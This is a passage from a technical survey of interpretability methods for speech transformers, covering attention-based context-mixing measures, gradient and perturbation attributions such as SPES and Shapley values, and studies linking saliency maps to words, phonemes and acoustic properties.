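Attention norm leaves out the residual connection. Kobayashi's team added it, along with layer normalisation, in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). They defined a context-mixing ratio, which is the norm of what comes from other positions divided by the sum of that norm and the norm of what the position keeps from itself. If A and B together add a vector of norm 0.48 to a frame that keeps a vector of norm 4, the ratio is 0.48/4.48, or about 0.11. In the text models they studied, the ratio was well below 0.5.

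This makes context look less important than it is. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that the vector a frame keeps already contains context added by earlier layers. As a rough illustration, if each of twelve layers took 11 percent of the vector from other positions, only about a quarter of the final vector (0.89¹² ≈ 0.25) would have stayed at its own position throughout.

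In *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation* (2022), Alastruey, Ferrando and colleagues applied the extended norms to a model that translates English speech into German, Spanish or Italian text. They adapted the formula to networks that normalise vectors before attention, as most speech models do. About 65 percent of the total contribution in an encoder layer came from a position's own vector, and much of the rest from its neighbours.

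They then trained new models in which layers 4 to 12 could attend only to a narrow window. For German, the windows were 5 to 21 positions wide, while an average recording had 166 positions. These windows excluded 13 to 23 percent of the measured contributions, yet translation quality hardly changed (22.49 against 22.53 on the BLEU scale, where higher is better). So a model can learn to translate without those distant contributions. But the original model may still have used them, since Alastruey and colleagues did not cut the connections in that model.

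### Value zeroing

Attention norm also omits the feed-forward layer, which holds most of an encoder layer's parameters. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, an earlier text paper by the researchers behind the French homophone study, introduced a method that covers the whole layer. To measure what frame $j$ contributes to frame $i$, value zeroing works as follows:

1. Run the layer normally and keep its output for frame $i$, the vector $\tilde{x}_i$.
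2. Set frame $j$'s value vector to zero in every head. Leave all queries and keys alone, so that the attention weights stay the same.
3. Recompute the rest of the layer, including the residual connections and the feed-forward layer, to get the altered output $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$.
4. Compare the outputs by cosine distance:

$$\mathrm{VZ}_{i\leftarrow j} = 1-\cos\big(\tilde{x}_i,\ \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\big)$$

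A score of 0 means that the direction of frame $i$'s vector did not change, and a larger score means a larger contribution. Mohebbi and colleagues print this formula for speech with the cosine alone, which, read literally, would give the highest score to a frame that contributes nothing. The original paper and *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024), which applies the method to text, both specify cosine distance.

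Deleting frame $j$ from the layer's input would be simpler, but it would also change the frame's query and key, and through them the attention weights of every other frame. The measured change would then combine the loss of frame $j$'s information with a redistribution of attention.

Cosine distance grows roughly with the square of a small angle, so it can exaggerate differences between contributions. Suppose frame $i$ keeps the vector (1, 0), A adds (0, 0.08), B adds (0, 0.40), and the feed-forward layer does nothing. Zeroing A turns the vector by about 4 degrees, a distance of 0.002. Zeroing B turns it by about 21 degrees, a distance of 0.067. B's score is about 30 times A's, although B added only five times as much. Value-zeroing maps may therefore look more sharply focused than attention-norm maps of the same layer. Cosine distance also ignores any change in the vector's length.

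The team first tested the method on sentences with a missing word whose form depends on one other word. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" calls for "do". BERT chose the correct form 96 percent of the time, so it presumably used the cue. Raw attention identified the cue words less well than random scores did, while value zeroing identified them more clearly than the other context-mixing methods. In layers where value zeroing found a larger contribution from the cue, a probe also tended to be better at telling singular from plural.

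### From frames to words

A score from one 20-millisecond frame to another is of little use to a reader, so Mohebbi and colleagues grouped frames into words. They used an automatic aligner to find when each word starts and ends, then converted the times to frame numbers. A word spoken between 0.60 and 0.98 seconds covers roughly frames 30 to 49.

Let $I$ be the set of frames in the word being represented and $J$ the set of frames in the word whose contribution they want to measure. For attention norm, they averaged over all pairs of frames and over the $H$ heads. For value zeroing, they silenced all the value vectors of word $J$ at once and averaged the change over the frames of word $I$:

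$$\mathrm{AN}_{I\leftarrow J} = \frac{1}{|I||J|H}\sum_{n\in I}\sum_{m\in J}\sum_{h}\lVert\alpha^h_{n,m}v^h_mW^h_O\rVert$$

$$\mathrm{VZ}_{I\leftarrow J} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{n\in I}\Big[1-\cos\big(\tilde{x}_n,\ \tilde{x}_n^{\neg J}\big)\Big]$$

Attention norm divides by the number of frames in $J$, so a word does not score higher just because it is long, but value zeroing removes the whole word, so a long word can have a larger effect.

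In an encoder-decoder model, the same calculation works between audio frames in the encoder, between text tokens in the decoder, and from audio frames to text tokens through cross-attention. As a last step, Mohebbi and colleagues rescaled the scores to sum to one across all the words in a sentence. This makes layers easy to compare, but the rescaled scores, like attention weights, don't show how much the target depends on context overall.

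### The French homophones

Most attribution methods can't be checked against a known correct answer, but French spelling provides a partial one. A model that reliably writes the silent *s* in *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books") must have identified the plural from *les*, which sounds different from the singular *le*. This shows that the model uses the cue, but not in which layer.

Mohebbi and colleagues searched the French test set of Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences. The test set has 26 hours of speech, and they kept 1,000 recordings from it. Of these, 720 pair a determiner with a noun, 257 a pronoun with a verb, and 23 a noun phrase with a verb. They left out nouns whose plural may sound different from the singular, such as those ending in *-al*.

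The pronoun cases are less clear-cut than the others. *Il* and *ils* sound the same before a consonant, so the spoken pronoun may not indicate whether the subject is singular or plural. Before a vowel, the plural adds a /z/ between the pronoun and the verb, and an aligner could assign that sound to the verb.

The team tested the base, small and medium versions of Whisper, which have 6, 12 and 24 layers respectively in both the encoder and the decoder. They compared these with two 24-layer wav2vec 2.0 models that produce French text through CTC. XLSR-53 was pretrained on 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages, and XLSR-1 on 7,000 hours of French. They used randomly initialized copies as a baseline for the scores and the probe.

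| Test | wav2vec 2.0 models | Whisper models |
|---|---|---|
| Cue's contribution to the target in the encoder | High in middle layers (10, 12 and 15 in XLSR-53) | Near the untrained baseline; slight rise in layers 19–21 and 23–24 of the medium model |
| Cue's contribution in the decoder | No decoder | High, especially from the written cue |
| Probe for singular or plural | Accuracy peaks around layer 10 | Encoder accuracy rises gradually, with a jump at layer 20 of the medium model; decoder accuracy is near 100 percent, but also very high without training |
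| Silence the cue in the audio | Confidence in the target falls sharply | Little change |
| Blank the cue in the text | No text input | Confidence falls sharply |
| Silence and blank the cue | No text input | Confidence falls sharply |

Value zeroing and attention norm largely agreed on these patterns. The cue's share was larger under value zeroing in Whisper's decoder, which may partly be because cosine distance produces more sharply focused scores. Raw attention was nearly uniform across layers and gave little indication of where the cue mattered.

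The wav2vec 2.0 models have only audio as input, so the number must come from there. The scores indicate where in the audio it comes from, and the probe and the silencing test make that location more believable. There would be reason to distrust a score if it had peaked in layers where a probe could not yet detect the number, or if silencing the cue had had no effect.

Whisper could use either the spoken *les* or the written one. For *On y trouve un aéroport* ("There is an airport there"), the value-zeroing map of decoder layer 10 shows *trouve* drawing heavily on the written *On*, and *aéroport* on the written *un*. Mohebbi and colleagues suspect that the decoder relies more on its own text because written tokens are easier to use than encoded sound.

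However, the silencing test holds the written text fixed. When the researchers silence the spoken *les*, the decoder still receives the *les* it produced from the full recording. In ordinary use, a silent gap might have led Whisper to write something else, which would have changed the number of the noun. So the spoken cue still affects the spelling of *livres*, but mostly through the written cue. An explanation that scored only the audio's effect on this one token, with the text held fixed, would give the spoken cue little importance.

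The cross-attention scores show that the decoder also takes in information from the spoken cue, yet silencing that cue barely changes the output. Part of the input can contribute to a vector without affecting the prediction, because later layers may not use that contribution or may get the same information from elsewhere.

Whisper's encoder does use context for other purposes. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, created 700 synthetic recordings in which an unexpected word sounds like a more plausible one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper-large-v3 wrote the plausible word in 153 of them, and the audio language model Qwen2-Audio did so in 251. The researchers traced part of this bias to the encoder by replacing the activity of individual components with what the same components produce for white noise. They found that context in the encoder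 could override what the speaker had said.

This rules out the general claim that the encoder only processes sound and the decoder only handles context. It doesn't contradict the French results, because expecting "rice" after "white" differs from grammatical agreement, and Glazer and colleagues used a larger Whisper model.

The choice of examples matters here too. Mohebbi and colleagues kept only recordings in which all five models transcribed the cue and the target correctly, while Glazer and colleagues analysed mistakes. People often want an explanation because the output is wrong, and the French study doesn't show how the scores behave in those cases. It also has only one cue per target, so it can't show what happens when cues reinforce or contradict each other. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* examines sentences with several cues, but in text models.

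### Combining the layers

Value zeroing and attention norm describe one layer at a time. Connecting an input frame to a vector twelve layers later requires chaining the scores across layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout, which treats the attention weights as shares and multiplies the matrices of successive layers. This adds up the contributions of all paths between two frames. For example, if frame 12 supplies 0.3 of frame 20's vector in one layer, and frame 20 supplies 0.4 of frame 40's vector in the next, the path through frame 20 contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

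The original version represents the residual connection by mixing each attention matrix with the identity matrix in equal parts:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I,\qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The equal split is an assumption, and the low mixing ratios Kobayashi's team measured suggest it gives context too much influence in each layer. Later methods keep the multiplication but use different matrices. ALTI, from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), scores each position by how close the vector it adds is to the attention block's output. In all twelve comparisons, covering three text models and four datasets, removing the words ALTI ranked highest lowered the models' confidence more than removing the words the extended norms ranked highest.

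A second paper, *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022), extends ALTI to encoder-decoder models and separates the contribution of the source sentence from that of the translation written so far. The Whisper results depend on this distinction, though the paper deals with text.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested how well chained scores match what a model uses by comparing them with the fall in BERT's confidence when each input word was blanked out. With scores combined by rollout, value zeroing had the highest rank correlation with these falls, but it was still weak, at 0.26 in the pretrained model and 0.31 after further training on the task. ALTI reached 0.17 and 0.19, attention norm 0.19 and 0.14, and raw attention about −0.1 in both.

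One problem is that multiplying the attention matrices assumes each layer passes on its input in fixed proportions, but the feed-forward layers transform vectors nonlinearly. The matrices also contain no negative numbers, so one path cannot cancel another. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention propagates information, not of how the hidden vectors change.

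### Blocking connections and watching the output

Attention knockout avoids the chaining problem by measuring the effect on the final output. The experimenter sets the attention scores from one group of positions to another to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those weights zero. Unlike value zeroing, this redistributes the blocked weight to other positions. In a head that attends only to frames A and B, blocking A would raise B's weight from 0.2 to 1 and its contribution from 0.40 to 2.0. The measured effect therefore includes both the loss of A and the increase in B's contribution.

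In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used knockout on four audio language models, which feed encoded sound and a written prompt into a large language model. In five neighbouring layers at a time, they blocked the route from the audio to the prompt, from the audio to the answer, or from the prompt to the answer.

Blocking the direct route from audio to answer consistently damaged transcription. It had a comparatively weak effect on multiple-choice questions about sounds, where blocking either of the routes through the prompt did more harm. For these questions, the models seem to first collect the relevant information at the prompt's positions and then use it from there to answer.

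The same paper gives an example of a network failing to use information it encodes. When Zhang and colleagues joined two recordings, Audio-Flamingo-Next still transcribed them almost perfectly, with its word error rate rising only from 1.68 to 1.86 percent. But its accuracy on questions about spoken commands fell from 96.67 percent for single recordings to 43.67 percent for joined ones. Some of that fall must come from harder questions, since with joined recordings the model also had to say which command came first or where it occurred. Even so, probes could often still recover the relevant properties of the sounds from the prompt's vectors.

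*AudioLens* (2025) found a larger role for the direct route. It tested whether three audio language models could name properties such as a speaker's gender by completing a sentence like "The gender is". Masking the audio positions during self-attention usually caused a marked drop in both the information about the property and the accuracy of the prediction. The models and prompts differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so the route may depend on how the question is worded as well as on the task.

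The number of layers blocked at once could also affect the results. *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs* (2026) blocks nine layers at a time in its main analysis and reports similar patterns across depth with windows of one to thirteen layers. It also measures the change in the probability of the correct answer, which can reveal effects too small to change the model's choice.

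These experiments block whole groups of positions, such as all the audio. They can show that an answer depended on a direct connection to the sound, but not which word, frequency or tone of voice it depended on.

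## Attribution to the input signal: gradients, perturbations and acoustic cues

To find out which part of a recording an output depended on, researchers usually treat the whole network as a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into one number, such as the score for "decrease". They then divide that number, or a change in it, among the parts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of the recording.

### Gradients

The quickest scores come from the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each part. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps for image classifiers. In its usual form, gradient saliency is

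$$s_i=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

One backward pass gives a gradient score for each of the 32,000 samples in a two-second command. But this score measures the response to a tiny change in a sample, which can be very different from the sample's contribution to the prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan illustrate this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) with the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat, so its gradient beyond $x=1$ is zero even though the input has raised the output from 0 to 1.

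Suppose $x$ is the strength of a cue in the recording. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient saliency gives the cue no importance, even though removing it would lower the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, and it is often present when a classifier is confident. Once the word "down" is clear enough, making it slightly clearer doesn't change the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

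$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying its average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. Approximating the integral takes about 20 to 300 gradient computations.

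For a waveform with silence as the baseline, every point on the line is the same recording at a lower volume. If the network's early layers even out differences in volume, the output will hardly change until the recording is almost silent. The attributions still add up correctly, but they depend mostly on how the network responds to extremely quiet speech.

### Removing parts

Other methods remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods differ in how they remove a part, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each part's influence.

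The simplest is feature ablation, also called leave-one-out or occlusion. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered up portions of an image in this way to see which ones a classifier needed. The score of a part is the fall in the output without it:

$$r_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Ablating cues one at a time fails when the cues are redundant. Suppose two cues, $a$ and $b$, both have strength 1, and the output is $f=\max(a,b)$. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of 0, although removing both would reduce the output to 0.

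LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes several parts at once. It makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts missing, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results. If $z_i$ is 1 when part $i$ is present and 0 when it is missing, LIME looks for the coefficients $\phi_i$ that minimise

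$$\sum_z \pi(z)\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z_i$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. The coefficients are the attributions.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the formula

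$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\Big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\Big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all parts and $f(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present. The formula gives the average change in the output from adding part $i$, taken over every possible order of adding the parts one at a time. For $\max(a,b)$, adding $a$ first raises the output from 0 to 1 and adding it second changes nothing, so its average over the two orders is 0.5. By symmetry, the average for $b$ is also 0.5.

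It is worth comparing this with a case where the model needs both cues, $f=\min(a,b)$:

| Method | Either cue is enough: max(a, b) | Both cues are needed: min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 each | 1 each |
| LIME, without the penalty | 0 to 0.5 each | 0.5 to 1 each |
| Shapley values | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

The LIME scores depend on the weights $\pi$. They match the ablation scores if the copy with both cues missing has almost no weight, and they are 0.5 in both cases if all four copies count equally.

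Shapley values detect redundant cues that ablation misses, but they don't distinguish redundant cues from cues that are both necessary. Computing ablation scores as well would tell the two cases apart. Redundancy also produces very flat maps. If any half-second of a four-second recording is enough to identify the speaker, each of the eight half-seconds gets a Shapley value of 0.125.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given way of removing parts of the input, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the output, absent parts get 0, and a part's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the part contributes more. These conditions don't settle which attribution is better in every case. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$, which is the smaller number all along the straight line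 from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values split the output equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

Computing exact Shapley values also requires the model's output for every subset of parts, which means 32 runs for the five words of a command but about 6 × 10²⁹ for its 99 frames. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets, using LIME's regression with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

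### What counts as a part, and as its absence

None of these formulas determines how the input is divided into parts. In *Explainability for Speech Models*, Fucci and colleagues argue that an explanation should cover all the dimensions of the representation that the model receives. They criticise earlier work that explained two recognisers by scoring the waveform, even though one takes spectrograms and the other takes mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact summary of the spectrum. Scores on spectrograms can also show differences between frequencies. In one study they cite, which examined a classifier of speakers' gender, low frequencies, where pitch is found, received higher scores.

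A model like wav2vec 2.0 takes the raw waveform as input, so there is no spectrogram to score. Attribution methods can instead score the output of its convolutional layers, before self-attention mixes information across frames. But the 512 coordinates of each vector are unlabeled learned features, and summing their scores gives only one score per frame.

The baseline is harder to choose because silence, which seems the natural choice, can itself be evidence. In a waveform, silence is a run of zeros. Integrated gradients with a silent baseline give every silent sample a score of exactly 0, because $x_i-x_i'=0$, and replacing a pause with silence leaves the input unchanged. Neither method would therefore show that a model relied on the length of pauses.

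Zero also means different things in different representations. In a spectrogram normalised for each utterance, zero is the average energy, which is much louder than silence. At the output of the convolutional layers, a vector of zeros may not correspond to any sound.

Removing parts of the signal also creates unnatural audio, such as a sentence with abrupt gaps. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may fall simply because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (2020) found that a version of LIME for audio gave different explanations depending on what filled the gaps. Filling them with the excerpt's average magnitude worked best. At least two of the chosen segments then matched an explanation based on ground-truth annotations for around 84 percent of excerpts.

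A better filler may reduce the problem without removing it. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) tested three fillers on three kinds of network, using 1,100 clips of general audio. Even when a filler replaced the whole clip, the networks favoured particular classes, which varied with the filler. When it replaced only part of a clip, 41 to 77 percent of the change in the output was at right angles to the change the attribution was meant to capture. The clips were not specifically speech, but explanation methods that replace parts of a speech recording also require a choice of filler.

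### SPES, step by step

SPES, the method that Papi and colleagues used as their reference for cross-attention, was designed with these problems in mind. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, explain each token of a transcript or translation separately:

1. An image-processing algorithm groups neighbouring spectrogram bins with similar energy into patches, so that a patch tends to follow the outline of a sound. It does this at three levels of detail, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second. A two-second command gets 800 to 1,200 patches of roughly 13 to 20 bins each.
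2. SPES makes 20,000 altered copies of the spectrogram. In each, every patch has a 50 percent chance of being replaced with zeros, which here means the utterance's average energy.
3. The model receives each copy together with the text it originally wrote before the token. SPES compares the new probabilities $\tilde p$ with the original ones $p$ over the whole vocabulary, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $r=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{\tilde p(v)}$. This is 0 if nothing changed.
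4. The score of a bin is the average of $r$ over all the copies in which that bin was hidden.

Step 2 uses zeros as filler because engineers often train speech models on spectrograms with blocks zeroed out. Fucci's team trained their own models this way, so the altered copies should resemble those models' training data more closely than copies with another filler would.

Hiding many patches at once also helps when cues are redundant. In the $\max(a,b)$ example, using the fall in the output instead of the divergence for simplicity, $a$ scores 0.5 because $b$ is also hidden in half the copies where $a$ is hidden. But an irrelevant bin still scores 0.25, because both cues are hidden in a quarter of the copies, so only the differences between bins are informative, not the absolute scores.

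The divergence is calculated over all the tokens the model might have written. Replacing it with the fall in the probability of the chosen token gave clearly worse results in deletion tests on English talks. However, the divergence is never negative, so a region gets a high score if hiding it changes the probabilities, even by making the chosen token more likely. A SPES map therefore doesn't distinguish sound that supported a word from sound that counted against it.

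SPES also scores the tokens the model has already generated, by randomly zeroing their vectors 2,000 times. When the model predicts a closing question mark in a Spanish translation, the opening "¿" often gets the highest score. The maps over sound were most scattered for tokens with little basis in the audio, such as punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker.

Fucci and colleagues suggest using SPES to tell whether a token came from the speech or from the text. This needs some care, because SPES rescales the speech and text scores separately to the same mean and spread before putting them on a common scale. If hiding the sound mattered ten times as much as hiding the text, the final scores would not show that difference.

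To check the scores across frequencies, they compared 143 occurrences of "so" with 46 of "no". The scores for "so" were high above 4,000 hertz, where the hiss of /s/ lies, and those for "no" peaked near 300 hertz, where the low murmur of /n/ lies. Both sets of scores also had peaks at frequencies typical of the vowel the two words share.

### Why this word and not another

When a model translates "I am curious" into Italian, it has to choose between *curiosa* for a woman and *curioso* for a man. An ordinary SPES map for *curiosa* mostly marks the sound of "curious", which the model needs for either form. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts SPES to explain why the model chose the feminine. It compares the word the model produced, the target $t$, with the alternative it did not produce, the foil $f$.

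Researchers on text models usually subtract the change in the foil's probability from the change in the target's. Conti and colleagues instead measure the change in the target's share of the two:

$$S_{\text{diff}}=\big(p(t)-\tilde p(t)\big)-\big(p(f)-\tilde p(f)\big),\qquad S_{\text{rel}}=\frac{p(t)}{p(t)+p(f)}-\frac{\tilde p(t)}{\tilde p(t)+\tilde p(f)}$$

Suppose *curiosa* has a probability of 0.8 and *curioso* 0.001. Hiding one region makes the word unintelligible and cuts both probabilities to a tenth of their original values. Hiding a second region, which affects gender, changes them to 0.6 and 0.2. The difference score ranks the first region higher, at 0.72 against 0.40. The relative score ranks the second region higher, at 0.25 against 0, because hiding the first doesn't change the ratio between the two forms.

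The same thing happened on real recordings. The team used 975 French words referring to the speaker, taken from a 72-million-parameter model's translations of English talks. Maps made with the difference score correlated at 0.93 with ordinary maps, so they were hardly contrastive. The correlation was 0.33 for the relative score.

They also had to compute the probability of whole words, because the model generates words in pieces. The Italian *studente* (a male student) is also the beginning of *studentessa* (a female student). In one sentence the model generated *studentessa*, but multiplying the probabilities of the pieces gave 0.908 for *studente* and 0.899 for *studentessa*. When they also required the word to end there, the probability of *studente* fell to 0.004.

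To test the maps, they hid the highest-scoring regions and counted how often the model switched to the other gender. With 5 percent of the spectrogram hidden, over 70 percent of feminine words became masculine, counting only cases where the model still produced either form. Only about 30 percent of masculine words ever became feminine.

Conti and colleagues suspect that the model writes the masculine by default and needs evidence in the voice to write the feminine. If so, the 70 percent is harder to interpret, because almost any damage to the audio might make the model revert to its default. They don't report how often hiding random regions has the same effect. Their results on other models are more reassuring. In Conformer models trained on the same talks, hiding 10 percent of the spectrogram switched the gender of 30 to 60 percent of the words, in both directions, which a masculine default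 alone cannot explain. In a follow-up, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), hiding the top 1 to 20 percent flipped the gender in 37 to 47 percent of examples across languages and models.

### From a map to a named cue

A saliency map contains thousands of scores. Before researchers can conclude that "the model used the word 'up'", they have to link those scores to a named unit, such as a word.

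Words are the easiest parts of the signal to name. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024) used a transcription system to find the start and end of each word, silenced words in the waveform, and scored each word's importance with ablation and with LIME. They explained the predictions of wav2vec 2.0 models on 3,793 English household commands and 942 emotional utterances, and those of a multilingual model on 1,441 Italian commands.

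The ablation scores for "Turn up the bedroom heat" were mostly as expected. "Bedroom" scored 0.997 for the location, "heat" scored 0.550 for the object, and "up" scored 0.545 for the action "increase". But "the" scored 0.260 for the action, slightly more than "Turn" at 0.250. The segment for "the" may have contained the end of "up", or the gap left in the middle of the sentence may have affected the model's prediction, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

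Averaged over many recordings, such scores can expose mistakes. The spoken word "pause" was rightly associated with the action "deactivate", but also, wrongly, with "decrease". Hiding the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence in the predicted action about twice as much as hiding random words. Thirty-five people with some knowledge of machine learning rated the explanations 3.1 to 3.4 out of 4 for plausibility. The approach is less useful when the evidence isn't in the words. Pastor and colleagues also left out pauses in the speech, assuming that they don't affect classification.

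Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Phonetics*, examined the individual speech sounds within words. They ran SPES on a Conformer recogniser with 113 million parameters, using 2,191 recordings of read English sentences that it had transcribed without error. The recordings come with exact times for every speech sound. They kept the top 3 percent of bins in each map and checked whether these included the frequencies that phoneticians consider distinctive.

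For vowels, these are the formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. The lowest two largely determine which vowel a listener hears. For fricatives such as /s/ and /f/, the team used the frequency at which the noise is strongest. Plosives such as /t/ and /p/ consist of a closure, when the mouth blocks the air, and then a release with a short burst of noise. For these, the team used the strongest frequency of the burst. The table shows how often each cue was among the top bins.

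| Cue | Men (%) | Women (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First formant, all vowels | 71.4 | 64.8 |
| Second formant, all vowels | 73.7 | 72.4 |
| Third formant, all vowels | 46.5 | 47.2 |
| Fourth formant, all vowels | 28.9 | 29.1 |
| Noise peak of "sh" | 76.4 | 75.1 |
| Noise peak of /f/ | 20.3 | 8.4 |
| Burst of /t/ | 72.5 | 78.7 |
| Burst of /p/ | 22.1 | 22.0 |

The top bins also covered nearly the full duration of most vowels, and more of a plosive's release than of its closure. Fucci and colleagues conclude that the recogniser uses much the same cues as human listeners, at least where the cues are well defined.

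This is plausible, but SPES may favour such a result. It replaces hidden bins with the average energy, which changes a strong resonance greatly but a bin of medium energy very little. The lower formants usually have more energy than the higher ones, and the noise of "sh" is stronger than that of /f/. Some of the pattern in the table could therefore reflect how much each mask altered the sound. Comparing the cues with other bins of equal energy would help separate the two explanations.

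Speech sounds can also be a convenient unit when the output isn't a transcript. Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, studied a synthetic speech detector that puts a small convolutional classifier on top of a frozen WavLM. They used Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a convolutional layer by their gradients and sums them, to produce one curve over time for "genuine" and another for "fake". They then aligned the curves with the phonemes and pauses.

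On ASVspoof 5, a large collection of genuine and synthetic speech, the importance of many sounds, including /l/, /s/ and /f/, differed significantly between the systems that produced the fakes. The importance of pauses differed too, notably between text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. The detector's error rate also varied widely, from below 4 percent in some cases to more than 20 or even 40 percent in others.

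In this set-up, though, the scores belong to vectors that have already passed through WavLM's self-attention, so a high score on /s/ may reflect evidence from elsewhere in the recording. Taylor and colleagues warn that Grad-CAM doesn't establish causes and that the scores may reflect correlated features such as a segment's length or pitch.

Emotion in speech has no obvious units in time, so Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025), in *Beyond Saliency*, measured the acoustic properties of the sound where the saliency map was highest. They trained a small convolutional network on spectrograms from two collections of acted speech. The network classified the emotion correctly in 63 percent of clips from CREMA-D, which has 7,442 clips by 91 actors, and in 99 percent of clips from TESS, which has only two speakers.

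The researchers took the five highest-scoring 0.15-second windows from each saliency map and measured six properties that experts associate with emotion, including loudness, pitch and breathiness. With maps that trace relevance backwards through the network, the windows from correctly classified CREMA-D clips had an average loudness of 2.03 sones for anger and 0.19 for sadness. This fits the theory that angry voices are louder.

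But angry recordings are louder throughout, so even randomly chosen windows would show a difference. Comparing the windows with the whole clip they came from is more informative. For anger, the windows were 0.43 sones louder than the clip, but their pitch was 2.55 semitones lower, although anger raises pitch according to the theory. However, the average pitch for sadness corresponds to about 30 hertz, far below any speaking voice, presumably because windows without a measurable pitch counted as zero. The pitch differences may therefore partly reflect how many windows contained voiced sound.

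Nasr and colleagues treat agreement with the theory as a sign that the explanations are faithful, but it is better evidence of plausibility.

### Where the evidence lies and what it was

Maps of this kind only show where the evidence is, whichever units they use. A tenth of a second of a vowel carries the speaker's pitch, the formants, the loudness and the quality of the voice. A spectrogram doesn't fully separate them, because the harmonics whose spacing reflects the pitch also carry the energy of the formants. Hiding a region removes all of these properties together. Even if Conti and colleagues' maps correctly show which bins made the model write *curiosa*, they don't show whether the model used the pitch of the voice or its resonances.

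One way to find out is to change a single property and leave the rest of the recording intact. Pastor and colleagues did this alongside their word scores. They shifted the pitch, changed the speed, and added noise or reverberation, each at several strengths. The score for a property $p$ is the average fall in the probability of the predicted class $k$ over the set $X_p$ of altered recordings:

$$r(x,p)=\frac{1}{|X_p|}\sum_{\tilde x\in X_p}\Big[f_k(x)-f_k(\tilde x)\Big]$$

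For "Turn up the bedroom heat", the predictions changed only when the pitch moved by three semitones or more. On average over all the English commands, lowering the pitch reduced the probability of the predicted action by 0.12, adding reverberation reduced it by 0.27, and adding noise reduced it by 0.37.

These numbers measure how sensitive the model is to a change, which is not quite the same as what it used. Adding noise makes the words harder to recognise, so a high score for noise doesn't mean the quietness of the original recording was a reason for the prediction. Editing can also introduce faults, such as audible traces left by pitch-shifting software, and the model may respond to those. Pastor and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their word scores but not of these numbers.

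*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) changes one property of a voice at a time, by about as much as that property normally varies within a speaker, and measures the effect on the score of a probe trained to detect pain. To control for editing faults, it compares each edited version with one that went through the same resynthesis without the change. More energy at high frequencies moved the score towards pain and longer pauses moved it away, while loudness and average pitch had smaller effects. The control showed that an apparent effect of speech rate came from the resynthesis.

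Loudness was the property of the recordings most strongly associated with pain, so measuring what is typical of the sound, as Nasr and colleagues did, would have ranked it first. But changing loudness affected the probe less than changing the pauses or the balance of frequencies. The experiment left out breathiness and two measures of irregularity in the voice because the edits often failed to change them. It also tested a probe, so it doesn't establish which of these cues an audio language model uses when it answers a question about pain.

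## What makes an internal dimension interpretable

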